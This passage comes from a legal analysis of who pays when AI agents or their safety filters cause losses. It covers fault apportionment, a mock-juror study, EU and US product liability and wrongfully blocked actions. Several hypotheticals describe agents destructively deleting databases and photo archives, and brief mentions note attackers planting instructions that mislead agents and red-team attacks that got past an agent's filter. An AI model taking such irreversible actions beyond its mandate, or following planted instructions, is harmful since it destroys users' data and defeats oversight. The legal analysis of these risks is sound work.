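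Under English law, defendants who together cause a loss are generally each liable for all of it, and a judge divides it between them under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. According to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*, the Court of Appeal has held that judges should give most weight to each defendant's responsibility for the damage. Bad behaviour after the deletion, such as misleading the client about it, might therefore increase a vendor's share only slightly.

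### How mock jurors divide blame when an AI is involved

An AI agent can make the jury's task harder, because some people want to blame the software itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to that blame when the law gives it nowhere to go. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked each to judge two of four invented cases, each involving a loss of $100,000:

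- a scammer used a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped;
- a man with a kidney condition damaged his kidneys after a friend gave him an AI-written diet and advised him to fast as well;
- an AI system leaked an author's unpublished novel after an editor had uploaded it;
- an AI system deleted an electronics shop's records from a server that the shop shared with a restaurant.

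The last case closely resembles the allowed deletion. The restaurant's owner gave the AI system the server password and asked it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The shop's owner managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. In all four cases, one company had both developed and deployed the AI system. The researchers call this company the deployer, but its role is closer to that of the model provider in the retailer's case. The restaurant's owner, whom they call the user, is closer to the retailer.

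Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law uses shares of fault to determine payments, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator displayed what each party would pay. A random third of the participants learned only comparative fault and several liability. The rest learned one rule with a threshold, such as the rule that bars claimants who are 50% at fault from recovering damages.

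Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did so more often when the AI company had helped cause the harm. The AI system received some of the fault in 37% of responses to the deletion case and about 10% of responses to the diet case.

Three participants who judged the leaked novel each first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, one moved its 15% to the company. Another spread it roughly in proportion, which gave the author 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%. The third raised the author to 25% and the editor to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. Under comparative fault, the third participant's change would cost the author an extra $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

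Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage." Assuming that the AI company should absorb all of the AI system's fault, they find that blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). Assuming instead that everyone's share should grow in proportion, they find leakage in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the company, because the higher one also counts people who only raised everyone's share in proportion.

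Participants rarely changed their findings to get around a threshold. In the last phase, 10 of 258 responses (3.9%) from people who had learned a threshold rule crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from people who had not. Nine of the ten crossings favoured the victim. One participant lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, which restored his right to compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. None of the people who crossed a threshold and explained their decision mentioned the money.

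None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own. Together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the fault threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The test was weak for contributory negligence, because only 23% of the relevant responses started in the range where the researchers expected that rule to influence people. Participants also decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. In an earlier study of real verdicts, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where that would bar the claim, although other differences between the states could explain the result.

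Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception to several liability. A victim could recover full compensation from any one of two or more parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together accidentally cause a single harm. The researchers argue that users often have less money than AI companies, so victims may go unpaid when blame shifts to users. They note that Nevada and Oregon already preserve joint and several liability for some pollution cases. They also accept that the exception could burden small AI companies and would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 responses.

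None of the experiment's scenarios included a separate filter vendor, so its results don't show how jurors would treat a company whose product failed to stop somebody else's agent. It is also unclear whether the exception would apply to such a company. A vendor arguably deploys generative AI if its filter runs on a language model, but not if the filter only applies fixed rules. If the exception did apply and the retailer were insolvent, the client would receive $90,000 instead of the $30,000 available under several liability, and the vendor would owe $60,000 instead of $20,000.

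### How indemnities move the loss after a verdict

A contribution claim divides a loss among the parties at fault, while an indemnity can shift all of it to one of them. Under Texas statute, a contractual right to indemnity prevails over the rules on dividing fault.

Suppose the retailer had bought its filter on terms like Guardrails AI's, which require customers to cover outsiders' claims arising from the product's outputs. The vendor would pay the client $20,000 and then demand that amount from the retailer, whose total would rise to $80,000. If the model provider had a similar indemnity, the retailer would pay the full $90,000, although the jury assigned it only 60% of the fault.

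The retailer would have a good defence in Texas. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that an indemnity covers a party's own negligence only if the contract states that intention in specific terms. A general promise to cover claims about the filter's outputs may not be specific enough. The indemnity also doesn't protect the vendor if the retailer is insolvent, and in that case joint and several liability could triple what the vendor pays.

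A liability cap can also affect the division. If the loss were $700,000, the vendor's 20% share would be $140,000, and the client could claim that sum from the vendor because it never agreed to a cap. If the retailer paid the client first and then sought contribution, the vendor would argue that the $60,000 cap in its contract with the retailer covered this claim too. If that argument succeeded, the retailer would bear the remaining $80,000 of the vendor's share.

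### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

A Colorado law restricts such indemnities and divides fault between the companies involved, but only for certain discrimination claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. If somebody sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide liability between the system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for.

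The law does not create joint and several liability or change existing law on it. It generally voids contract terms that make one company cover damages for the other's own part in the discrimination, though both companies can still buy insurance. A developer could not use its standard terms to pass its share back to the deployer, as the vendor in the retailer's case might.

The law would not apply to the deleted database or the two payments, because none of them involves discrimination. The law also expressly excludes technology used for cybersecurity and fraud prevention. It might apply to a hiring agent's filter if the filter's blocks affected which applicants got interviews and the vendor had designed the filter for that purpose. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on January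 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

### What the logs must prove

To assign fault sensibly, a court has to know which decision let the deletion through. The useful records are the exact command, the data that the filter received, its answer and the time it took, the version and settings in force, and what the platform did next. Different records point to different parties:

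| What the logs contain | Likely failure | Whose conduct it points to |
|---|---|---|
| No request to the filter | Faulty connection, or an exemption for that type of action | Whoever set up the connection or wrote the exemption |
| A late answer, after which the command ran | Slow service combined with an "allow" default | Vendor for the delay, retailer for the setting |
| An answer of "allow" | Misjudgement, or missing information about what the agent could delete | Vendor, or the retailer if it never stated the limits |
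| An alert but no block | Filter left in detect-only mode | Retailer |
| An answer of "block", after which the command ran | Failed enforcement | Company that runs the agent platform |

If the claim concerns a bad update, an expert should run the recorded command through both the previous version of the filter and the one in use that day. One run may not be enough because the results may vary. If the old version blocked the command in 90 of 100 runs, the client would have strong evidence that the update caused the loss. This test is impossible if the vendor has deleted the old version or never recorded what the filter received.

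Often one company holds the record that matters. The retailer may have the agent's command, for example, while only the vendor knows why its filter allowed it. The client can demand these records once a lawsuit begins, but a vendor that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days may no longer have them. As soon as the client discovers the loss, it should therefore write to every company involved and ask them to keep their records.

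In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it expects litigation. If it fails to, and the lost records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge may also tell the jury to presume the lost records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone complained would normally bring no penalty.

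Colorado's new law requires developers to keep records, such as version identifiers and lists of changes, for at least three years. These records would help an expert identify the right version, but the law covers only some systems and does not expressly require a log of each decision.

Courts have occasionally helped claimants who could not know what had happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all of them, so they had to explain the injury. A client could make a similar argument when three companies control all the records, but courts have seldom extended *Ybarra* beyond medical cases.

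Missing logs can hurt a defendant too. In Texas, a judge cannot ask the jury to assign fault to a company unless there is sufficient evidence against it. If the retailer blames the filter vendor but cannot obtain its logs, the jury may not be able to assign the vendor a share. The retailer's share would then rise from 60% to 75% if the jury kept the remaining shares in proportion, and the missing evidence would cost it $15,000. A contractual right to the vendor's decision records would reduce that risk if the contract also required the vendor to keep them long enough.

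## Is a faulty filter a defective product?

A client that never gets the vendor's logs may be unable to prove that anybody was careless. Strict product liability would not require that proof, but the client would still have to prove that a defect caused its loss.

The classic argument for this rule comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote separately that the bottler should pay even if it had been careful. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards that its customers cannot, and can spread the cost of injuries across everyone who buys the product. California adopted strict liability in 1963, most other states followed, and the European Community adopted it in 1985.

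### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and lists software as a product, which settles an old argument over whether it is one. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text covered only products sold after December 9, and the old law covered only those sold before that date, so a product launched on the 9th would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

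Software already on the market stays under the old law, but a substantial modification after the new rules' start date may bring it under them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. A routine patch to a filter probably doesn't meet that test, though giving a chatbot the power to delete files could well do so.

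Under the European Union's product liability directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Information is not a product, but a filter vendor's defence that its "allow" is only information looks weak. The alleged defect is in the program that produced the answer, and according to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage when it runs.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

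The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts its own name on it. A company that sells an agent under its brand is liable for the whole agent, even if it bought the model and the filter from others. The maker of either component is also liable if that component was defective and made the agent defective. The injured person can collect the full amount from any company that is liable.

The brand owner is liable only for defects in components that it integrated or agreed to. It does not agree to an add-on merely by making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. If a customer connects CrowdStrike's filter to Copilot Studio, Microsoft may not be liable for a defect in that filter. The injured person could still sue CrowdStrike, because the filter is itself a product.

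Microsoft's own default allows an action if the checking service doesn't answer in time. Under the preamble, a product that relies on an internet connection can be defective if it "fails to maintain safety" when the connection is lost. A claimant would argue that a safe product would refuse a deletion without an answer from the service, even if it still allowed routine email.

A business that builds an agent for itself may also be a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of such a product counts as putting it into service. The Austrian consultant Alex Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a firm doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. That is surely right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but a retailer that assembles its own purchasing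 agent can't be confident that it is only a user.

### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it, a factor that closely fits safety filters. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so HiddenLayer's statement that its product may not detect every attack would not be a complete answer to a claim that the product is defective.

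A vendor can improve its filter without admitting that the old version was defective. For example, the changes Anthropic made to auto mode after Apollo Research's attacks would not by themselves prove a defect in the earlier version.

The rules on evidence may help claimants more than the definition does. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

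The duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so it does not help where a vendor routinely deleted its logs before anyone complained. A claimant may then need one of the directive's other presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The preamble's example is, again, an exploding glass bottle.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
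- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. That defence fails if the cause was an update under their control, or the lack of an update needed for safety, so a filter vendor that sends out a bad update remains liable. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, so it would rarely help a filter vendor that has published its own miss rate. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm survey updated in August 2026, found that most countries with published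 laws or bills keep this second defence, but that Finland's bill does not.

A contract cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a cap like the $100 in Anthropic's American consumer terms would not affect the claim. The liability is also not reduced if a third party contributed to the damage, for example an attacker who planted the instruction that misled the agent. Companies can still divide the loss among themselves by contract.

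### Losses outside the directive

None of the hypothetical retailer's three cases leads to a successful claim, because the directive protects only natural persons and only against certain kinds of damage. These are death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss.

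The retailer could not recover its losses in either payment case under the directive, because it is a company and what it lost was money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its brand strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. It makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves losses from an AI agent with its client. A family whose household agent paid €3,000 to a fraudster could not recover the money under the directive either.

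The client in the allowed deletion lost data rather than money, but it is a business and used the data for business. A freelancer is a natural person but would still have no claim, because the files were for work. The directive is stricter about data than about objects. If an agent destroys a laptop that a teacher uses for both lessons and family films, the directive covers the laptop but not a file used for both purposes. Lawmakers said they excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

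These claimants can still sue under national contract or negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. Both companies and individuals could have used it, although national law would still have determined which losses they could recover.

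The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it gives a business no claim for damages when an agent deletes its records.

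### A family's photo archive

A consumer's claim can succeed. Suppose a family buys a household assistant from a well-known brand. The assistant uses another company's model and a third company's filter. When a parent asks it to remove duplicate photographs, it deletes all 30,000 pictures, including the online copies, and the filter allows every deletion.

The pictures are private data, so their destruction is covered. Deleting an entire archive in response to a request to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, which would let the court presume the assistant was defective. The family would need to sue only the brand. If it also sued the filter vendor, it would point out that the filter was meant to prevent such deletions. The vendor would have a good defence if the brand had told it to exempt photo folders from checking, because a component maker is not liable for a defect that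 results from the main manufacturer's design or instructions.

The family is likely to receive less than it hopes for. If a free backup exists, there may be no compensable loss. If a specialist charges €1,500 and recovers half the pictures, the family can claim the €1,500. The missing half has almost no market value, and compensation for its sentimental value depends on national law. German law generally compensates non-material harm only where a statute provides for it, mainly for injuries to the person. A German family might therefore win and receive €1,500 for the loss of 15,000 photographs. A court could reduce that amount if it blamed the family for not keeping a separate copy.

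### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

All 27 member states must adopt national laws by December 9, 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Another twelve had draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

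Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Consultation on Austria's ministry draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

A delay matters to claimants because an EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. A family in a country without the new law would have to sue under the old one. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. If that fails, the family may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

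Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by December 9, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's 1985 rules. That Act doesn't clearly cover software supplied without a physical object, and it doesn't cover damage to business property.

### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed on whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability, defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

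A filter vendor would rely on *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that a scoring system was not a product. New Jersey's courts used the system to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. A mother sued the foundation behind it after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man released days earlier. The court reached its conclusion partly because nobody had distributed the system commercially and partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. The first reason wouldn't help a vendor that charges $60,000 a year, but the second might, because a filter also assesses a risk and recommends whether to allow an action.

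The client would respond by citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. A month later a New York trial judge allowed product liability claims against TikTok's and Instagram's owners over the death of a boy who had been riding on top of a subway train. Both rulings came early in the cases. Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning in that case.

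Under Conway's approach, the client should frame its claim around how the filter works. It could allege that the filter never receives edits to certain folders, or that it allows commands when it runs out of time. Those are clearly design choices rather than ideas or expression.

#### Component makers

Under the Restatement, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound but made the finished product dangerous, the maker is liable only if it took a substantial part in the integration. For example, a company that sells ordinary steel isn't liable just because a customer uses it to make a badly designed ladder.

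A general-purpose model is like the steel. A provider that only sells access to its model has a good argument that the retailer designed the agent. That argument is weaker if the provider's engineers helped build the agent. In *Garcia*, Conway let the claim against Google as a component maker continue because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI. A filter vendor has less protection from this rule because the client's main complaint would be that the filter itself was defective. A vendor that wrote the retailer's blocking rules also took part in the integration.

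#### Bills in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. It would also restrict contract terms that limit this liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

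A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would instead have made developers of certain large models liable for injuries to people who weren't using them, if the model's conduct would count as negligence or an intentional wrong in a human. That would have treated a mistaken agent more like a careless employee than a defective product. The bill did not pass that year. California's AB 316 is in force but doesn't make software a product.

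The difference between the EU and the US is greatest for business data:

| Loss | EU directive | US strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payment | Not covered: company, financial loss | Unlikely: financial loss |
| Blocked payment | Not covered: company, financial loss | Unlikely: financial loss |
| Client's deleted database | Not covered: company, professional data | Possible if software is a product and data is property |
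| Family's deleted photographs | Covered, but little money | Possible on the same two conditions |

American strict liability has no general exclusion for business property, so the client may have a claim in the US that the EU directive rules out. But the client would have to win two disputed points before a jury considered whether the filter was defective.

### Is one mistake enough?

If one bottle in a million explodes, the bottler is strictly liable to the person it injures, and the safety of the other bottles is no defense. The Restatement calls this a manufacturing defect because the bottle departed from its intended design. This precedent is difficult for filter vendors because a client might argue that a filter that lets through one destructive command in a thousand has failed in the same way.

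The vendor would reply that the filter did not depart from its design. Every customer had the same program, and a program that estimates risk will sometimes be wrong. If that is right, the client must prove a design defect, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

Auto mode provides an example. Its second stage reduces wrongful blocks but lets more harmful actions through, so the client could propose the first stage alone as a safer design. At Anthropic's published error rates, the two designs compare as follows for 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful:

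| Design | Harmful actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 3.4 | 40 |
| First stage only | 1.3 | 848 |

The alternative stops about two more harmful actions and wrongly blocks 808 more good ones. If each interruption costs $25, that comes to roughly $9,700 for every harmful action stopped. The alternative is hard to call reasonable for an agent that edits draft documents, but it looks sensible for one that can erase a $700,000 database. (The rates come from different samples, so the result is only illustrative.)

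The client would do better to propose a narrower change. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are permanent deletions, using only the strict first stage for those would add about eight wrongful blocks, at a cost of $200. A vendor would struggle to explain why it had not at least offered customers that setting.

Not every state requires the claimant to propose a better design. Since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a claimant in California can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2015, Florida's highest court also declined to require an alternative design. Ordinary consumers may have no clear expectations about a business filter, so the risk-benefit test seems more suitable.

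European courts ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, and English judges applying that test have disagreed about whether a known, unavoidable risk makes a product defective. *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the virus, and for part of the period no test could detect it. The judge still held that the infected blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had not accepted the risk. Two later High Court judgments on hip implants were more flexible, allowing a court to weigh a product's benefits and consider whether anyone could have avoided the risk.

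Under the 2001 approach, a consumer's filter could be defective if it failed to block a single deletion and the seller had promised that the family could leave the assistant unattended. Under the later approach, the vendor could argue that people are safer with a filter that stops most harmful actions than with no filter. The preamble to the European Union's directive does not fully support either side, because a failure to prevent damage is only one circumstance among several. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a German report on the reform, Nicolas (2026) expects the first court decisions to clarify which software errors justify compensation.

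The kind of mistake should matter more than the overall rate. If the filter allowed a command to erase a whole drive when nobody had asked for any deletion, the public is entitled to better. If the user wrote "clean this up" and the filter misjudged how much the user meant, it is much harder to justify calling the filter defective. Running the recorded command repeatedly would help here too. Ninety-five wrong answers in 100 would point to a specific weakness that the vendor could have found by testing. If there were only one, the court would have to return to the comparison with the bottle and decide whether a rare random error in software is a flaw or simply how the product works.

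### Brakes that fire without cause

A wrongful block can be a defect too, at least when the interruption is dangerous. The best comparison is automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if it predicts a collision. It can fail to brake for a real obstacle, or brake hard for a bridge or a railway crossing and expose the car to a collision from behind.

American regulators treat both a car's failure to brake for a hazard and braking without one as safety failures. The standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted in 2024 requires cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. It also tests whether they brake wrongly when crossing a steel plate in the road or passing between two parked cars. In those tests the system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. No comparable public standard limits wrongful blocks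 by AI filters.

In the leading case, *In re Nissan North America Litigation*, owners in ten states alleged that Nissan's system braked for obstacles that did not exist. A federal judge in Tennessee allowed them to sue as classes in 2023, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in November 2024. The appeals court found that the judge had not examined closely enough whether all the cars shared one defect, given that Nissan had changed the braking software several times. It also found that the judge should have tested the reliability of the owners' expert evidence before relying on it. The appeals court did not decide whether false braking was a defect.

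Customers of a filter vendor would have the same difficulty suing together, since filters change far more often than cars and each customer sets its own rules. The Nissan owners also relied on warranty and consumer-protection law, and sought money because their cars were worth less than they had paid. Their case supports the idea that a protective system can be faulty because it acts too readily, but it offers little guidance on strict liability for an injury.

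An older airbag case, *Perez-Trujillo v. Volvo* (1998), comes closer. A federal appeals court applying Puerto Rican law revived the strict liability claim of a worker hurt when an airbag inflated without a crash. The court held the airbag to the ordinary rules on defective design, even though it was a safety device.

A filter could cause similar harm by blocking a protective action. Suppose a household agent detects a burst pipe and tries to close the water valve, but the filter mistakes the command for an attack and blocks it, and the family's kitchen floods. In the EU, the family could claim for the damaged kitchen and could argue strongly that a product sold to prevent damage should not block attempts to limit it. In the US, the rule against recovering purely financial loss would not bar the claim, because the kitchen was physically damaged, but the family would still have to persuade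 the court that the filter was a product.

The retailer's blocked deposit is different because nothing was unsafe. Under the directive, defectiveness depends on safety, not fitness for use, so a filter that holds a genuine $40,000 payment may not be defective even though it works badly. Even if a court found it defective, neither system's product liability rules normally compensate losses like the retailer's $400,000 in lost profit.

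## Who can claim when a filter blocks a legitimate action?

A single blocked payment can cost several businesses money. Suppose the retailer had to pay its $40,000 deposit by a deadline to secure a shipment of furniture, part of which it had already promised to a hotel. The filter held the payment past the deadline. The furniture maker then sold the shipment to another buyer for $30,000 less, and the hotel spent an extra $25,000 on replacements.

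| Claimant | Loss | Most likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer (deployer) | $400,000 in profit | Contract, against the filter vendor | Standard terms exclude lost profits |
| Hotel (deployer's customer) | $25,000 | Contract, against the retailer | Little, unless the contract excuses late delivery |
| Furniture maker (outsider) | $30,000 | Tort, against the filter vendor | Purely financial loss and no intent to harm |

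The hotel has the strongest claim, because the retailer promised to deliver and generally owes damages for failing to, even if it was careful. A clause that excuses delays beyond the retailer's control probably wouldn't protect the retailer, because it chose the filter and set its rules.

The retailer could lose its claim even if the vendor had agreed to cover lost profits, because a claimant can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If the filter notified staff at noon and the deposit was due at five, they could have sent the money through the bank's website. The retailer's claim is much stronger if the filter held the payment without notifying anyone.

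The furniture maker can't sue the retailer for breaking a contract, because there was no sale without the deposit. It has no contract with the vendor either, and it could enforce the vendor's contract with the retailer only if the two companies had intended to give it that right. It therefore needs a claim in tort.

### When the only loss is money

The closest decision on a negligence claim like the furniture maker's concerns a spam filter. The Republican National Committee (RNC) emails supporters to ask for donations, and raises the most at the end of each month. It sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had been sending nearly all of its month-end emails to users' spam folders. The RNC claimed to have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations, according to *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), an early ruling in the case by the Eastern District of California.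 The RNC was not a Gmail user itself, so it was an outsider to Google's service.

The RNC lost on every claim. A federal appeals court decided the negligence claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), using the six-factor test from *J'Aire*, the case about the airport restaurant and the late building work. The ruling is not binding precedent, but the same factors would apply to the furniture maker in California:

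| Factor | RNC against Google | Furniture maker against filter vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant's transaction aim to affect the claimant? | No, Google filters email for its users | No, the vendor filters actions for the retailer |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Arguably | Yes, in general terms |
| How certain is the loss? | Uncertain | $30,000 on one sale |
| How closely did the conduct lead to the loss? | Unclear | One block, one missed deadline |
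| How blameworthy was the conduct? | Not discussed | Not very, for an honest mistake |
| Would liability prevent future harm? | It might deter useful spam filtering | It might deter useful safety filtering |

The furniture maker can prove its loss far more precisely than the RNC could. Its claim would probably still fail, because the vendor did not set out to serve it and the court in the RNC's case gave weight to the risk of discouraging filters. An English court would ask whether the vendor had assumed responsibility towards the furniture maker, which is hard to show when the vendor had never heard of the company.

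### When a block leads to injury

Suppose a care home uses an agent to monitor its fall sensors. A resident falls at night and the agent tries to message the ambulance service. The filter blocks the message because it contains health data and is going to an outside number. The resident lies on the floor for six hours and suffers kidney damage.

The economic loss rule does not apply here, so the resident can also claim for the financial consequences of the injury, such as extra nursing. The resident's claim against the vendor avoids the problem in *Moch*, the fire-hydrant case, where the water company had only failed to provide a benefit. The care home's filter stopped help that the agent was already summoning, so the resident is worse off than if the home had never bought a filter.

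In American law, under section 327 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carelessly prevents someone from giving aid can be liable if they knew or had reason to know that the aid was being offered and was necessary to prevent physical harm. A California appeals court relied on this rule in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). A customer ran from one bar to another to report that a man was in danger, and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender refused both, and the man was shot dead. The court held that the victim's son could sue the second bar.

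A vendor that sells its filter to care homes has reason to know that some messages will be emergency calls, so its defence is weaker than that of a vendor selling a general-purpose filter. In either case, the resident must still prove that the vendor was careless, for instance because it never tested the filter on emergency messages, and that an earlier ambulance would have prevented the injury. The care home may share the blame if it relied on the agent without a separate alarm. The vendor's liability cap does not bind the resident, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for injury or death that its negligence causes.

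### Interference and false accusations

An outsider that has lost only money may do better with a claim that doesn't depend on negligence. The best-known example is a dispute between two sellers of security software, Enigma and Malwarebytes. For eight years, neither company's program flagged the other's as a threat. In late 2016, Malwarebytes began flagging two of Enigma's programs and blocking customers from installing them. Enigma sued in 2017, alleging that Malwarebytes was retaliating over another lawsuit and had driven customers away.

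#### Interference with business

Enigma's claims included two kinds of interference. Under New York law, as the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) explains, a company that sues for interference with business relations must show that:

- it had a business relationship with somebody else;
- the defendant knew of the relationship and intentionally interfered with it;
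- the defendant acted purely out of malice or used dishonest, unfair or improper means;
- the interference damaged the relationship.

The court let this claim continue because Enigma could identify customers it had lost. It dismissed the other claim, for interference with contracts, because that requires somebody to break a contract, and customers who cancelled their subscriptions and asked for refunds had not done so.

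The furniture maker would probably fail at the second requirement, because the vendor's software misjudged one payment and nobody at the vendor knew the furniture maker existed. That could change if the furniture maker sent the vendor proof that its bank account was genuine and the filter kept blocking payments to it for months. The vendor would then know what its filter was doing, but slow customer service would still not be enough for a claim. The furniture maker would also need to prove malice or improper means or, in California, an independently wrongful act such as fraud. English law requires an intention to harm the claimant and unlawful means directed at a third party.

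#### False statements

Enigma also sued for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that a security company can make a false statement of fact by calling a rival's program "malicious" or a "threat". The majority reasoned that a program either contains harmful code or doesn't, but it considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be true or false. The dissenting judge, Patrick Bumatay, thought all these labels were opinions about where a program falls on a spectrum.

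The case then returned to the trial court, which had dismissed it twice. In June 2024, the court let it continue. According to *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (Tushnet, 2024), the warnings could count as advertising because, as the judge noted, Enigma alleged that they appeared during free trials, beside a button inviting users to upgrade. Enigma still has to prove that the labels were false.

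The furniture maker might sue for defamation if the filter's message to the retailer identified it as a fraudster. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award for a similar mistake. A credit agency told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, when one of the contractor's former employees had. A student working for the agency had confused the two. The Lanham Act wouldn't help the furniture maker, because it doesn't compete with the filter vendor and a message about a blocked payment is not an advertisement.

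Defamation may therefore be the furniture maker's best claim, because it protects reputation and doesn't always require intent to harm. But the claim depends heavily on the filter's wording. "This account belongs to a known fraudster" is a statement of fact, while "This payment needs review" is true even if the payment is genuine. A risk score of 87 out of 100 falls between the two, and a court might treat it as an opinion. Many states also protect honest warnings between people who share a legitimate interest, which would usually include a filter vendor and its customer.

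#### Unfair competition

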